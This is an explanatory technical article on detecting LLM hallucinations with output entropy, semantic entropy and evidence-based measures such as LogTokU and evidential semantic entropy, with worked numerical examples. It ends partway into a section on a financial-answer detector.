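# High Output Entropy and Weak Evidence as Warning Signs of AI Error

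## What output entropy and supporting evidence measure

A large language model (LLM) is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its answers read smoothly whether or not they are true, so their wording does little to help readers spot mistakes. Researchers call a fluent statement that is false or unsupported a hallucination, and many hallucination detectors measure either output entropy or supporting evidence. Output entropy measures how widely the model's probability is spread over the answers it could have given. Supporting evidence is whatever backs up the answer it gave, either in documents supplied to the model or in its training.

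A system can estimate output entropy and the strength of supporting evidence while it is producing an answer, without knowing the right answer, which makes both attractive as warning signs. Neither measures truth, because a model can return the same wrong answer every time and a document can be wrong. Studies also differ in which mistakes they try to catch. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, targeted confabulations, which they define as claims that are both wrong and arbitrary, so that the answer changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed. This definition excludes misconceptions that a model learned in training and repeats consistently. Most of the experiments in this field used small models or models now several generations old, so their results are hard to interpret without knowing which model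 was tested.

### From raw scores to an answer

Models handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step the model computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities that sum to 1:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i and pᵢ is its probability. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 for three candidate tokens become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. A decoding rule then picks one token. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, while sampling draws one at random according to the probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how strongly sampling favours the more probable tokens. The model adds the chosen token to the text and runs again, repeating until the answer ends. Because sampling is random, the same question can produce different answers on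 different runs.

Token entropy is the entropy of the probabilities at one of these steps:

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Entropy is measured in nats when it is calculated with natural logarithms. It is 0 when one token has all the probability and highest when every token is equally likely. *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (Pesaranghader and Li, 2026) gives the example of a sentence about the Bank of Canada and interest rates, where the next word is "raise" with probability 0.6, "cut" with 0.3 and "hold" with 0.1. The entropy there is 0.90 nats. A full answer has one entropy value per token, and a common way to get a single score is to average them, which *LProp* (2026) uses as a baseline.

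Sequence log probability scores the answer as a whole. The probability of a string of tokens s, given the question x, is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each one conditional on those before it. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log P(s | x) = Σᵢ log P(sᵢ | s₁ … sᵢ₋₁, x)

If an answer has three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, its probability is 0.36 and its log probability is about −1.02. Longer answers tend to have lower probabilities even when the model is equally sure of each token. If every token has probability 0.9, a three-token answer has probability 0.73 and a twelve-token answer 0.28. The usual fix is to divide the log probability by the number of tokens. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, point out that this works reasonably well in practice but has little theory behind it, and that it in effect assumes long answers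 are no more uncertain than short ones, which is sometimes untrue.

### Counting meanings instead of wordings

A bigger difficulty than length is that the same fact can be phrased in many ways, and each phrasing counts as a separate outcome in the token probabilities.

Kuhn and colleagues illustrate the difference between entropy over strings and entropy over meanings with the question "What is the capital of France?" If a model would answer "Paris" with probability 0.5, "Rome" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1, the entropy over these answers is 0.94 nats, which is appropriate because the model is close to undecided. If the second answer were "It's Paris" instead of "Rome", the entropy over strings would still be 0.94, but 90% of the probability would be on one meaning, so the entropy over meanings would be only 0.33. Token entropy has the same problem, because at the first token the model splits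 its probability between "Paris" and "It", which are two ways to begin the same answer.

Semantic entropy is the entropy over meanings. To estimate it, a system samples several answers to the same question, sorts them into groups that mean the same thing, adds up the probability in each group, and computes the entropy of the group totals:

P(c | x) = Σ P(s | x), summed over the answers s in group c

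SE(x) = −Σ P(c | x) ln P(c | x), summed over the groups c

When the model's probabilities are unavailable, Farquhar and colleagues use a discrete version in which P(c | x) is the share of sampled answers in group c. They found that it performed about as well.

Take ten sampled answers to a question about the year a company opened an office. Six say 2011, three say 2012 and one says 2009, each in its own words. The shares are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the semantic entropy is

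−(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90 nats.

If all ten sampled answers are 2011, they form one group with a share of 1, and the semantic entropy is 0 because ln 1 = 0. If all ten differ in meaning, the entropy is ln 10, or about 2.30, the maximum for ten samples.

An entropy estimate of 0 can be misleading. A model that strays from its usual answer one time in ten will still produce ten matching answers about 35% of the time, and the estimate will then be 0 when the true value is at least 0.33. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026), a survey of uncertainty measures for LLMs, cites work showing that both the probability-weighted and the discrete estimates are generally too low.

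The entropy score also depends on how answers are grouped by meaning. The standard test is two-way entailment, which puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other, given the question. Kuhn and colleagues used a small language-inference model for this test. When they checked 300 answers by hand, it was right 92.7% of the time on one set of questions and 95.5% on another. Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026) reported less reassuring results in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*. They took 1,000 pairs of correct answers that differed greatly in length, such as "It is Paris." and a longer sentence to the same effect. Entailment models gave these pairs an average similarity of only 0.29. Putting such answers in separate groups makes a language model look undecided when its answers agree. General-purpose sentence encoders, which compare texts by overall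 similarity, made the opposite error. They scored pairs at 0.91 even where the researchers had changed the key fact, which could put Paris and Madrid in the same group and hide a real disagreement.

Whether two replies match sometimes depends on how precise the answer needs to be. Farquhar and colleagues describe a question about when a broadcaster launched its digital service, to which LLaMA 2 Chat 70B sometimes replied "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". A quiz host would treat these as the same answer, but a lawyer might not. Farquhar and colleagues' method put them in different groups, which caused a false alarm.

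### Evidence in documents and evidence from training

"Evidence" has two senses in this literature, and they call for different measurements.

Documentary evidence is text supplied to the model along with the question. Many systems search a collection of documents and give the results to the model, which is called retrieval-augmented generation. A system can judge how well the text supports an answer by checking whether the text implies it, or by computing the likelihood gain, which is the rise in the answer's log probability when the documents are added to the question.

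Internal evidence strength is an estimate, made from the logits, of how much the model's training supports any answer at all. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2025) motivate it with a thought experiment in *Estimating LLM Uncertainty with Logits*. One model was trained on a question 3 times, with answers a, b and c. Another was trained on it 3,000 times, with the answers again divided among a, b and c. After softmax, the two models can have the same output distribution, and therefore the same entropy, although the second was trained on a thousand times as many examples.

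Softmax keeps the differences between logits but discards their overall level. Logits of 20 and 18 become probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12, and so do logits of 30 and 28. Ma and colleagues treat the overall level as a trace of accumulated evidence. They use a Dirichlet distribution, which is a probability distribution over probabilities, to convert the largest logits into an evidence total. This interpretation needs a separate argument, because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the model's predictions unchanged. *Estimating the Black-box LLM Uncertainty with Distribution-Aligned Adversarial Distillation* (2026) applies the idea to closed models by training a second, open model to imitate their responses and using the imitator's logits.

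A claim can easily have support in the supplied documents but not in the training data, or the reverse. For example, a hospital's new dosing protocol might appear only in the supplied documents, while the capital of France appears throughout the training data but is absent from most documents a search would return.

### Faithfulness and factuality

A claim can have support without being true. Researchers usually call a statement faithful if it follows from the documents supplied and factual if it is true. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) makes this distinction, but notes that some researchers treat the source text as the standard of fact, which removes it. Liang and colleagues call support from the context "grounding" and use "faithfulness" for whether an output reflects the model's own knowledge and reasoning, so readers need to check how each paper defines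 its terms.

*FaithBench* (2024), a test set for summaries, gives an example in which a passage states that water has a smell. If the model writes "water is odorless", a faithfulness check rejects the claim because the passage doesn't support it, even though it is true by common knowledge. The same check accepts "water has a smell", which is false but supported by the passage.

To test whether entropy predicts error, researchers need each answer marked right or wrong. Usually an automated judge does this by comparing the answer with a short reference answer. In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) describe the two rules such a judge might follow. Under the faithfulness rule, an answer is a hallucination if any claim in it lacks support in the reference. Under the factual rule, it is a hallucination only if some claim contradicts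 the reference or is specific and false. The rules agree on most answers but differ when a correct answer adds a true detail that the reference leaves out.

Researchers had a person label 900 answers from Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B for factual correctness, then compared automated judges with the human labels. GPT-5.4 flagged 144 of Mistral's 147 correct answers as hallucinations when the prompt was about faithfulness, but only 40 when it was about factual correctness. Claude Opus 4.7 was much less sensitive to the wording, wrongly flagging 28 of the same answers under the faithfulness prompt and 24 under the other. If a detector were scored against GPT-5.4's labels from the faithfulness prompt, its score would depend largely on whether answers went beyond the reference and little on whether they were true.

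### High or low entropy, strong or weak evidence

Crossing the two measurements gives four cases.

| | Strong evidence | Weak evidence |
|---|---|---|
| **High entropy** | Several answers may be correct, the question may have more than one reading, or the sources may conflict | The answer is probably a guess |
| **Low entropy** | The most reassuring case; the main remaining risk is that the evidence is false or out of date | A stable answer with little behind it, which may be right or may be a confident error |

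Ma and colleagues illustrate a version of this grid, using internal evidence, with a medical reply from LLaMA-2-Chat. Entropy was high and evidence weak where the model recommended the metal chromium to diabetes patients. At a comma, entropy was high and evidence strong, because many other tokens would also have fit. The fixed phrase "has been" had low entropy and strong evidence. Entropy was low and evidence weak where the model repeated the name of a supplement it had already mentioned. One token stood out there, mostly because it was in the preceding text.

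High entropy combined with weak evidence is the clearest warning because each measurement rules out the harmless explanation for the other. High entropy alone may only mean that the question has many good answers. When asked to name a US president, LLaMA-2 gave no candidate more than 0.377 probability at the start of the name, even though nothing was wrong with its answers. Weak documentary evidence alone may only mean that the search found nothing useful about a fact the model learned in training. *Detecting AI Hallucinations in Finance* (2025) found that the hallucinated answers it examined tended to have both signs, with high semantic entropy and little or no gain from the documents.

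Low entropy with weak evidence is harder to notice because the model assigns high probability to its answer and gives the same one when asked again. People normally take this consistency as a sign of reliability. When Ma and colleagues asked LLaMA-2 about the future of the universe, an unsolved question in physics, the probability of its answer was very high, which they attributed to the model having only one hypothesis. If such an answer is wrong, it is a confident error that entropy cannot reveal, since entropy is low for the same reason the answer is stable.

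A system also can't just flag every answer with low entropy and weak evidence. If "evidence" means documents, these answers include all the ordinary facts that a model gets right from memory while the search results are about something else. Separating the confident errors from these correct answers requires information beyond the two measurements, such as the results of a better search or an independent check.

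### What a running system can compute

Token entropy, sequence log probability and internal evidence strength require almost no extra computation. The model has already computed the logits to write the answer, and a system with full access only needs to keep them. Likelihood gain requires a little more computation, since the model has to score the same answer with and without the documents.

Limited access to token probabilities often makes output entropy hard to measure. Anyone running an open-weight model can see every logit, but customers of a commercial service see only what the provider chooses to return. *Certain but not Probable?* (2025) used services that return log probabilities, assigned the missing probability to a single "other" token, and warned that the resulting entropies were probably slightly too low. *Detecting AI Hallucinations in Finance* relies on log probabilities throughout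 and listed Claude and Gemini among the services that did not supply them as of late 2025.

Semantic entropy needs several samples. Ten is a common choice, and Farquhar and colleagues used ten for their sentence-length answers. This takes ten generations instead of one, plus the work of sorting the answers by meaning. Ten answers make 45 possible pairs, but each new answer only needs to be compared with one member of each existing group, so sorting them into three groups takes few comparisons. Discrete semantic entropy doesn't require access to the model's internals, so it works on any service that will answer the same question ten times.

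The remaining source is the hidden states, the long lists of numbers that the model passes from layer to layer before it computes logits. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict something from them. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) trains probes to predict semantic entropy, so a trained probe can estimate it from one run. Other probes learn directly from answers labelled right or wrong.

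Liang and colleagues show that information is lost when hidden states are converted to token probabilities, and again when token probabilities are converted to meanings. A method that uses only the later stage cannot recover what was lost. Experiments are needed to tell whether the lost information helps detect errors. In their experiments with two versions of Qwen2.5-7B and with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, hidden states added a small but real amount of information about errors to what 20 sampled answers already provided. For the instruction-tuned Qwen model, the only one they examined by confidence level, the addition helped most on confident errors. However, a probe that reads hidden states needs training data and full access to the model.

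### Scoring a warning signal

Suppose a system answers five questions and samples ten answers to each to estimate the risk.

| Question | Sizes of the answer groups | Semantic entropy | Answer returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | right |
| B | 9, 1 | 0.33 | right |
| C | 8, 2 | 0.50 | wrong |
| D | 6, 4 | 0.67 | right |
| E | 6, 3, 1 | 0.90 | wrong |

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the most common summary of how well the signal works. It is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher risk score than a randomly chosen right one. Two wrong answers and three right ones make six pairs. Entropy orders every pair correctly except C and D, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect signal would give 1. A value below 0.5 means the signal tends to give right answers higher risk scores than wrong ones. Cherif (2026),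 in *HalluScan*, found this with three of six detection methods, including semantic entropy, when tested on models of 1.5 to 3 billion parameters.

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so doubling every entropy in the table would leave it unchanged. It also doesn't show where to set the threshold for answering. In selective prediction, the system answers when the risk score is below a threshold and declines otherwise. Coverage is the share of questions it answers. With no threshold, coverage here is 100% and three answers in five are right. A threshold of 0.6 leaves A, B and C, for 60% coverage and two right out of three. A threshold of 0.4 leaves only A and B, both right, but coverage drops to 40% and the system declines D, which it had right. Farquhar and colleagues report this trade-off as rejection accuracy, the accuracy on a given share of questions with the lowest risk scores.

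If the model gives the same wrong answer ten times to a sixth question, F, the entropy for F is 0. At a threshold of 0.4, the system answers A, B and F and gets one of the three wrong. No stricter threshold can remove F without also removing A. The AUROC falls from 0.83 to 0.61, counting the tie between F and A as half, so this one confident error removes most of the signal's advantage over chance, which is 0.5.

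### From a signal to a cause

A threshold determines when a system holds back an answer, but the right response depends on what went wrong. Risk attribution means assigning a cause to a risk signal or a known error. Pesaranghader and Li group causes by whether they lie in the model, its data or the context it received, and argue that generic fixes waste effort. For example, if an answer is wrong because the facts have changed since training, giving the model a current document is a better remedy than retraining it.

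The same entropy can have different causes. If a user asks for the population of Georgia, the sampled answers may divide between the country and the US state. This is input ambiguity, and the system should ask which one the user meant. If the user asks for the birth year of an obscure painter, the answers may vary because the model never learned it. This is a knowledge gap, and the system should look the fact up, or search again if its first search returned the wrong painter. If the user asks for the name of any US president, the answers will vary because many are correct. This is output variability, and it needs no remedy. All three cases could produce groups of six, three and one, and a semantic entropy of 0.90. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a survey, notes that token-level measures also cannot by themselves separate uncertainty that comes from the data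 from uncertainty that comes from missing knowledge. Evidence helps identify the cause, since strong internal support makes a knowledge gap less likely, but it would not distinguish input ambiguity from output variability in these examples.

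## Theoretical arguments for separating disagreement from lack of evidence

Statisticians distinguish aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from variety or randomness in what a model is predicting, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from gaps in knowledge. More data can reduce only the epistemic kind. Under this division, output variability is aleatoric. The survey *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2025) also counts input ambiguity as aleatoric, because even a perfect model could not tell which reading the user meant.

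The division between reducible and irreducible uncertainty depends on what a system can observe. Liang and colleagues repeat a standard example of two classes that overlap when a classifier sees one feature but can be separated when it also sees a second. The uncertainty came from missing information, although it looked irreducible. Input ambiguity is similar, since a follow-up question can remove it.

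For a fixed setting, the usual formula splits the total entropy in two:

H[y | x] = E_θ H[y | x, θ] + I[y; θ | x]

Here θ stands for a model's parameters, and the formula covers many models that all fit the training data. The aleatoric part is the average entropy of the individual models. The epistemic part is the extra entropy that results from pooling their predictions when they disagree. If two models each assign probability 1/2 to the same two answers, the total entropy is ln 2, all of it aleatoric. If each model instead assigns probability 1 to a different answer, the total is still ln 2, but all of it is epistemic. Training many large language models to compare them costs far too much, so researchers have looked for ways to estimate the epistemic part from a single model.

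### Reading evidence from the logits

Ma and colleagues try to estimate the amount of evidence from the logits. Their method, LogTokU (logits-induced token uncertainty), starts from their thought experiment in which 3 training examples and 3,000 lead to the same probabilities. They also argue that when a question has several right answers, training makes those answers compete for probability. Standard training minimises the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If that token is "Barack", the update raises the probability of "Barack" and lowers that of "George". An example where "George" comes next does the reverse. So if four right answers are equally common, none can settle above 0.25.

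To recover the strength of evidence, LogTokU treats the K largest logits as the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution. These parameters behave like counts, so the distribution concentrates more tightly around one set of probabilities as their total increases.

αₖ = zₖ, and α₀ = Σ αₖ

AU = −Σ (αₖ / α₀) [ψ(αₖ + 1) − ψ(α₀ + 1)]

EU = K / Σ (αₖ + 1)

AU is the aleatoric uncertainty, the average entropy of the probability distributions drawn from the Dirichlet. EU is the epistemic uncertainty, which is 1 when there is no evidence and falls towards 0 as evidence grows. Differences of the digamma function ψ are easy to compute for whole numbers, because ψ(n + 1) − ψ(m + 1) = 1/(m + 1) + … + 1/n.

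If three tokens each have a logit of 1, EU is 3/(2 + 2 + 2) = 0.50 and AU is 1/2 + 1/3 = 0.83. When each logit is 20 instead, EU drops to 3/63 = 0.048 and AU rises to 1/21 + … + 1/60 = 1.08. Softmax gives every token a probability of one third in both cases, so token entropy is 1.10 in each and cannot distinguish them, while EU differs by a factor of about ten.

AU also changed, even though the tokens still had equal evidence, so the two measures are less separate than the theory suggests. When there is little evidence, the Dirichlet allows many lopsided distributions, which lower the average entropy.

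Ma and colleagues sort tokens into four quadrants by AU and EU and give each a gloss. The table shows one example of each, with total evidence of either 3 or 60. (A logit of 0 stands for a value just above 0, since Dirichlet parameters must be positive.)

| Three largest logits | EU | AU | Gloss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 0.50 | 0.83 | "I do not know" |
| 3, 0, 0 | 0.50 | 0 | "Lack knowledge, but I suggest" |
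| 60, 0, 0 | 0.048 | 0 | "I am sure" |
| 20, 20, 20 | 0.048 | 1.08 | "I know more than one answer" |

Ma and colleagues score a response's reliability by computing 1/(AU × EU) for each token and averaging the scores of the least reliable tokens. A token's score is low only when AU and EU are both high. The token with logits 3, 0 and 0 has an AU of 0, so it is rated perfectly reliable despite the weak evidence. Ma and colleagues accept this because the model at least has a suitable answer to suggest. But confident errors fall in this quadrant, so the score misses the dangerous case that their theory identifies. Ma and colleagues themselves fault sampling methods for missing answers that are consistently wrong.

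### The objection from adding a constant

The main objection to LogTokU is that the level of the logits may not mean anything, since a model with logits of 20 and 18 would write the same text as one with 30 and 28. Yet EU is 2/40 = 0.050 for the first pair and 2/60 = 0.033 for the second. Subtracting 20 from the first pair leaves 0 and −2, which a Dirichlet cannot use. *Estimating the Black-box LLM Uncertainty with Distribution-Aligned Adversarial Distillation* sets negative logits to zero, which makes the measured evidence depend even more on where zero is.

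Ma and colleagues raise this objection themselves, with the same numbers. They reply that training determines the overall level of the logits even though softmax ignores it. They rewrite the cross-entropy loss as the loss used in evidential deep learning, which trains networks to output evidence, plus a remainder that they say penalises shifts in the logits.

The reply doesn't work, because the parts still add up to the cross-entropy loss. If the right token has the higher logit, the loss is 0.127 for both pairs. The evidential part rises from 0.644 for the lower pair to 0.660 for the higher pair, so on its own it penalises the shift. But the remainder falls from −0.517 to −0.533, which cancels the penalty. Gradient descent uses the gradient of the whole loss, which is zero in the direction of the shift.

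An appendix offers a different argument, a proof that each training step increases the total of the top K logits. A step with learning rate η raises the right token's logit by η(1 − p), where p is that token's probability, and lowers every other token's logit by η times its own probability. These changes sum to zero over the whole vocabulary, so if the top K include the right token, their total rises by η times the probability outside the top K. Evidence does accumulate in this sense, but it does so by widening the gap between the top K logits and the rest, and softmax preserves differences between logits. The growth also slows as the top K gain probability. Once they hold 99.9% of it, another example adds only a thousandth of η, so the total is a poor measure of how many examples the model saw. The proof also assumes that training adjusts logits directly, but training adjusts weights that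 many predictions share.

*Semantic Energy* (2025), a later paper with the same lead author, largely concedes the point. It says that cross-entropy is insensitive to the scale of the logits, and that logits resemble a measure of evidence only because of how networks are initialised and regularised. The link between logits and evidence therefore depends on the particular training run and has to be checked by experiment.

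Ma and colleagues' experiments give the idea some support. They tested six LLaMA-2 and LLaMA-3 models with 3 to 70 billion parameters on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. When a text-similarity measure decided which answers were right, LogTokU beat token entropy by 2.4 to 7.5 points of AUROC (on a scale of 100). When Llama-3-8B judged the answers, the advantage shrank to 0.4 to 5.8 points. The advantage also depended on averaging only the least reliable tokens. For the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 model, LogTokU scored 79.8 against 72.5 for entropy with the 25 least reliable tokens, but 69.1 against 68.8 with all tokens.

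Another experiment used EU without AU. Models labelled the emotion in a tweet, and EU was used to decide whether they should offer a second label. This rule scored 1.6 to 11.4 points higher than one based on entropy across all six models. The top logits apparently contain useful information that entropy does not capture. That information may not be the number of training encounters, because the total of the top logits also reflects the gap between the leading tokens and the rest of the vocabulary. A better test would first subtract the average logit from each logit, then check whether EU still outperforms entropy.

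Ma and colleagues also exclude distilled models, which learn by copying a larger model's output probabilities, because copying can rescale the logits and erase any information they held. If two models can produce the same probabilities when only one has informative logits, users need to know how a model was trained before they trust its EU.

### Criticism of evidential deep learning

Evidential deep learning is older than LogTokU and has also drawn criticism. The network outputs Dirichlet parameters directly, and its loss includes a term that penalizes evidence the data don't support. The method is meant to estimate epistemic uncertainty from a single run of a single model.

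Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, worked out what such networks learn when training succeeds perfectly. For a wide class of these losses, the ideal parameter for each class is

α = 1 + ν × (true probability of the class)

where ν is the inverse of λ, a regularisation setting that the engineer chooses. With ten classes and λ = 0.01, the total evidence is 10 + 100 = 110, whether the network trained on a thousand images or a billion. Epistemic uncertainty ought to vanish as data accumulate, and here it stays put. In their tests on image classifiers, accuracy rose with more training data while the measured epistemic uncertainty barely moved. The aleatoric measure changed with λ, although it is supposed to describe the data.

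Shen and colleagues found that such networks can still detect unfamiliar inputs, because they learn to give high totals to the kind of data they trained on and low totals to other data. This might also explain LogTokU's results. To get epistemic uncertainty that shrinks properly, Shen and colleagues recommend training several models on different subsets of the data and then training one network to reproduce the spread of their predictions, which takes more computation.

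Other critics reached similar conclusions. Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024), in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, found that these losses can fail to determine a unique solution, and argued that the resulting measures of epistemic uncertainty are relative rather than absolute. A relative measure can rank answers by risk, which is all that AUROC requires, but a value of 0.05 would not mean the same thing in two different models. Meinert, Gawlikowski and Lavin (2022), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Evidential Regression*, examined the version that predicts numbers instead of classes and judged it a heuristic.

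The theorem weakens the case for LogTokU, although it does not apply directly because language models are not trained with evidential losses. Ma and colleagues defended their reading of logits by arguing that cross-entropy behaves like an evidential loss. Even if that argument had worked, it would have linked LogTokU to a method whose evidence totals do not count training examples.

### Allowing for answers outside the sample

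Normalising can also discard information when a system computes semantic entropy. Kunitomo-Jacquin, Marrese-Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Evidential Semantic Entropy for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, note that five or ten samples rarely cover every answer a model might give. The usual estimate rescales the probabilities of the sampled answers to sum to 1, which hides how much probability the model gave to answers that were not sampled.

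Their example is the question of whose coronation William Walton wrote the march "Crown Imperial" for. The model produces five different strings: two spellings of George VI, "queen elizabeth ii", "queen elizabeth" and "edward viii". These strings have a combined probability of 0.8 in one scenario and 0.4 in the other, in the same proportions. Rescaling the probabilities to sum to 1 gives 0.625 to George VI and 0.125 to each of the other three groups in both scenarios. Semantic entropy is therefore 1.07 nats in both, although in the second scenario most of the model's probability is on strings missing from the sample.

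Evidential semantic entropy leaves the probabilities unchanged. It uses evidence theory, an extension of probability theory in which one can assign an amount of belief to a set of possibilities without specifying how that belief is divided among them. The calculation for the second scenario is as follows.

1. List the distinct possibilities: George VI, Elizabeth II, some other Queen Elizabeth, Edward VIII, and anything else.
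2. Assign each sampled meaning its own probability. George VI gets 0.25, Elizabeth II 0.05 and Edward VIII 0.05. The vaguer answer "queen elizabeth" gets 0.05, which attaches to both Elizabeths together.
3. Attach the missing 0.6 to the whole list, since an unseen answer could belong anywhere.
4. Divide each shared amount equally among its members. George VI ends with 0.25 + 0.6/5 = 0.37, Elizabeth II with 0.05 + 0.05/2 + 0.6/5 = 0.195, and so on.
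5. Compute the entropy of the result.

The method gives 1.52 nats for this scenario and 1.27 nats for the one with less missing probability, so it distinguishes two cases that have the same semantic entropy.

Evidential semantic entropy can also separate answers on which every sample agrees. Falcon-40B-Instruct attributed the fictional Sergeant Cuff to Charles Dickens instead of Wilkie Collins, and it correctly gave "albedo" as the term for how well a heavenly body reflects light. Semantic entropy was 0 for both answers. The missing probability was 0.20 for the wrong answer and 0.10 for the right one, so evidential semantic entropy ranked the wrong answer as riskier. A confident error with almost no missing probability would still go undetected.

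Kunitomo-Jacquin and colleagues tested ten Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral models on four question sets, with five samples per question. Evidential semantic entropy had a higher AUROC than semantic entropy in 37 of the 40 combinations of model and question set, with an average gain of about 1.8 points. Most of the individual gains are smaller than the margins of error of about 2 to 4 points, so the main evidence for the method is how often it scored higher. However, the 40 combinations are not independent trials because they reuse the same four question sets. Missing probability alone was less dependable. On maths problems with Llama-2-13B-chat, it scored 77.9, compared with 85.6 for the full method.

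The method needs token probabilities and works only for short answers, because any particular long answer is so improbable that nearly all the probability would count as missing. It also measures total uncertainty without trying to split it. The ignorance it adds is the observer's ignorance of what else the model might have answered, not the model's ignorance of the world.

### Questions with more than one right answer

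Any method that uses output probabilities has a more basic limit. In *The Illusion of Certainty*, Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025) proved that entropy can stand in for epistemic uncertainty when each question has one right answer, but not in general when questions can have more than one.

They treat a question as a choice among K distinct meanings, with the model giving one answer at a time. The model's distribution over meanings is p. They assume that there is also a true distribution p*, which shows how likely each correct answer is, and that a good enough model could match it. They set aside ambiguity that a clarifying question would resolve. The model's total uncertainty then splits into

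CE(p*, p) = H(p*) + KL(p* ‖ p)

The left side is the cross-entropy. H(p*), the entropy of the true answers, is the aleatoric part. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence Σ p*(y) ln [p*(y) / p(y)], is the epistemic part. It is 0 when the model matches the truth and grows as the two move apart.

When only one answer is right, H(p*) is 0 and epistemic uncertainty reduces to −ln p(right answer). High entropy then implies high epistemic uncertainty. If entropy over three possible answers is at least 0.90 nats, no answer can have a probability above about 0.64, including the right one, so epistemic uncertainty is at least 0.44.

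Low entropy gives only a probabilistic guarantee, since a model can be certain and wrong. Let γ be the smallest probability that the top answer can have when entropy is at or below a threshold δ, and let L be the model's average loss. Then

Pr(EU ≤ −ln γ | H(p) ≤ δ) ≥ 1 − L / [−ln(1 − γ) × Pr(H(p) ≤ δ)]

A threshold of 0.325 nats corresponds to a γ of 0.90. If the average loss is 0.3 and 80% of questions fall below the threshold, the model's top answer is correct for at least 84% of those questions. If only 20% fall below it, the guarantee drops to 35%. The bound uses the average loss on the kind of questions being asked, so it guarantees little on a subject where the model is often confidently wrong.

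Both guarantees fail when several answers may be right. Suppose a model gives three answers probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, for an entropy of 0.90. If all three are correct and the true distribution has the same proportions, epistemic uncertainty is 0. If only the third is correct, it is −ln 0.1 = 2.30, and nine sampled answers in ten will be wrong. The model's distribution is the same in both cases, so any score computed from it is too. Tomov and colleagues prove this for every possible distribution and every such score. Comparing several models doesn't solve the problem either. Three models that are each certain of a different answer produce the highest possible estimate of epistemic uncertainty, but if the three answers are equally correct, the average of the models' distributions matches the true distribution exactly.

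A fixed entropy threshold is therefore safe only if the questions are known to have one answer each. One of Tomov and colleagues' test questions asks for an essential component of the fire triangle, and they estimate the true shares as 0.35 for heat, 0.36 for fuel and 0.29 for oxygen. A model that matched these shares would have an entropy of about 1.1, so a system with a threshold of 0.5 would decline to answer. If every option on a list were known to be equally correct, low entropy would instead be the sign that the model had failed to learn some of them. But systems usually have no information about how many right answers a question has.

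Their definition of epistemic uncertainty is stricter than most users would want. A model that always answers "heat" has a high KL because it omits fuel and oxygen, but it never gives a wrong answer, so someone who cares only about avoiding false statements could ignore this failure. The example with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 does not depend on the strict definition, because there the same distribution can produce either no false answers or mostly false ones.

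The proof covers only scores computed from the output distribution. It does not cover LogTokU or methods that use hidden states or documents. These methods may still fail, since the probes that Tomov and colleagues trained on hidden states also did poorly.

The theory was tested on two sets of questions with several right answers, one of 468 questions and one of 2,553, using versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 14B. Each answer's true share was estimated by counting how often Wikipedia stated that fact. On questions with one answer, semantic entropy ranked epistemic uncertainty correctly for 73% to 91% of pairs. This fell to between 52% and 59% on the smaller multi-answer set and between 57% and 67% on the larger one, where guessing gives 50%. Wikipedia counts are only a rough estimate of the true shares, but two other text collections gave similar results for Gemma 3 12B. The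 larger Gemma 3 27B did no better on multi-answer questions, scoring 52% on the smaller set compared with 93% on single-answer questions.

One option is to estimate ambiguity separately. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) notes that ambiguous questions can also leave entropy low when a model settles on one reading. *From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) therefore proposes listing a question's plausible readings before the model answers it, and measuring ambiguity from those. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) gave an error predictor information about ambiguity alongside the uncertainty scores, which improved its predictions for every model and dataset tested. This approach needs training questions already labelled as ambiguous or unambiguous.

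## Experiments that combine entropy with support from documents

Tomov and colleagues' proof applies only to scores computed from a model's output probabilities, so a system that also checks its answers against documents might do better. Researchers have tested this idea on errors they wrote themselves and on errors that models made, and the results were very different.

### Planted errors in financial answers

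In *Detecting AI Hallucinations in Finance*, Mainak Singha presents a detector called ECLIPSE. It predicts whether an answer is a hallucination, which Singha defines as an answer that the supplied passage contradicts or does not support. The design starts from a formula for risk:

p(hallucination) = σ(a(H − H_pref) − bC + c)

The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) turns any number into a probability. H is semantic entropy, C is the strength of the evidence in the passage, and H_pref is the best entropy for the task given that evidence. The constants a and b are positive, so risk rises with entropy and falls with evidence.

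To measure the evidence, ECLIPSE computes the likelihood gain:

ΔL = log P(answer | question, passage) − log P(answer | question)

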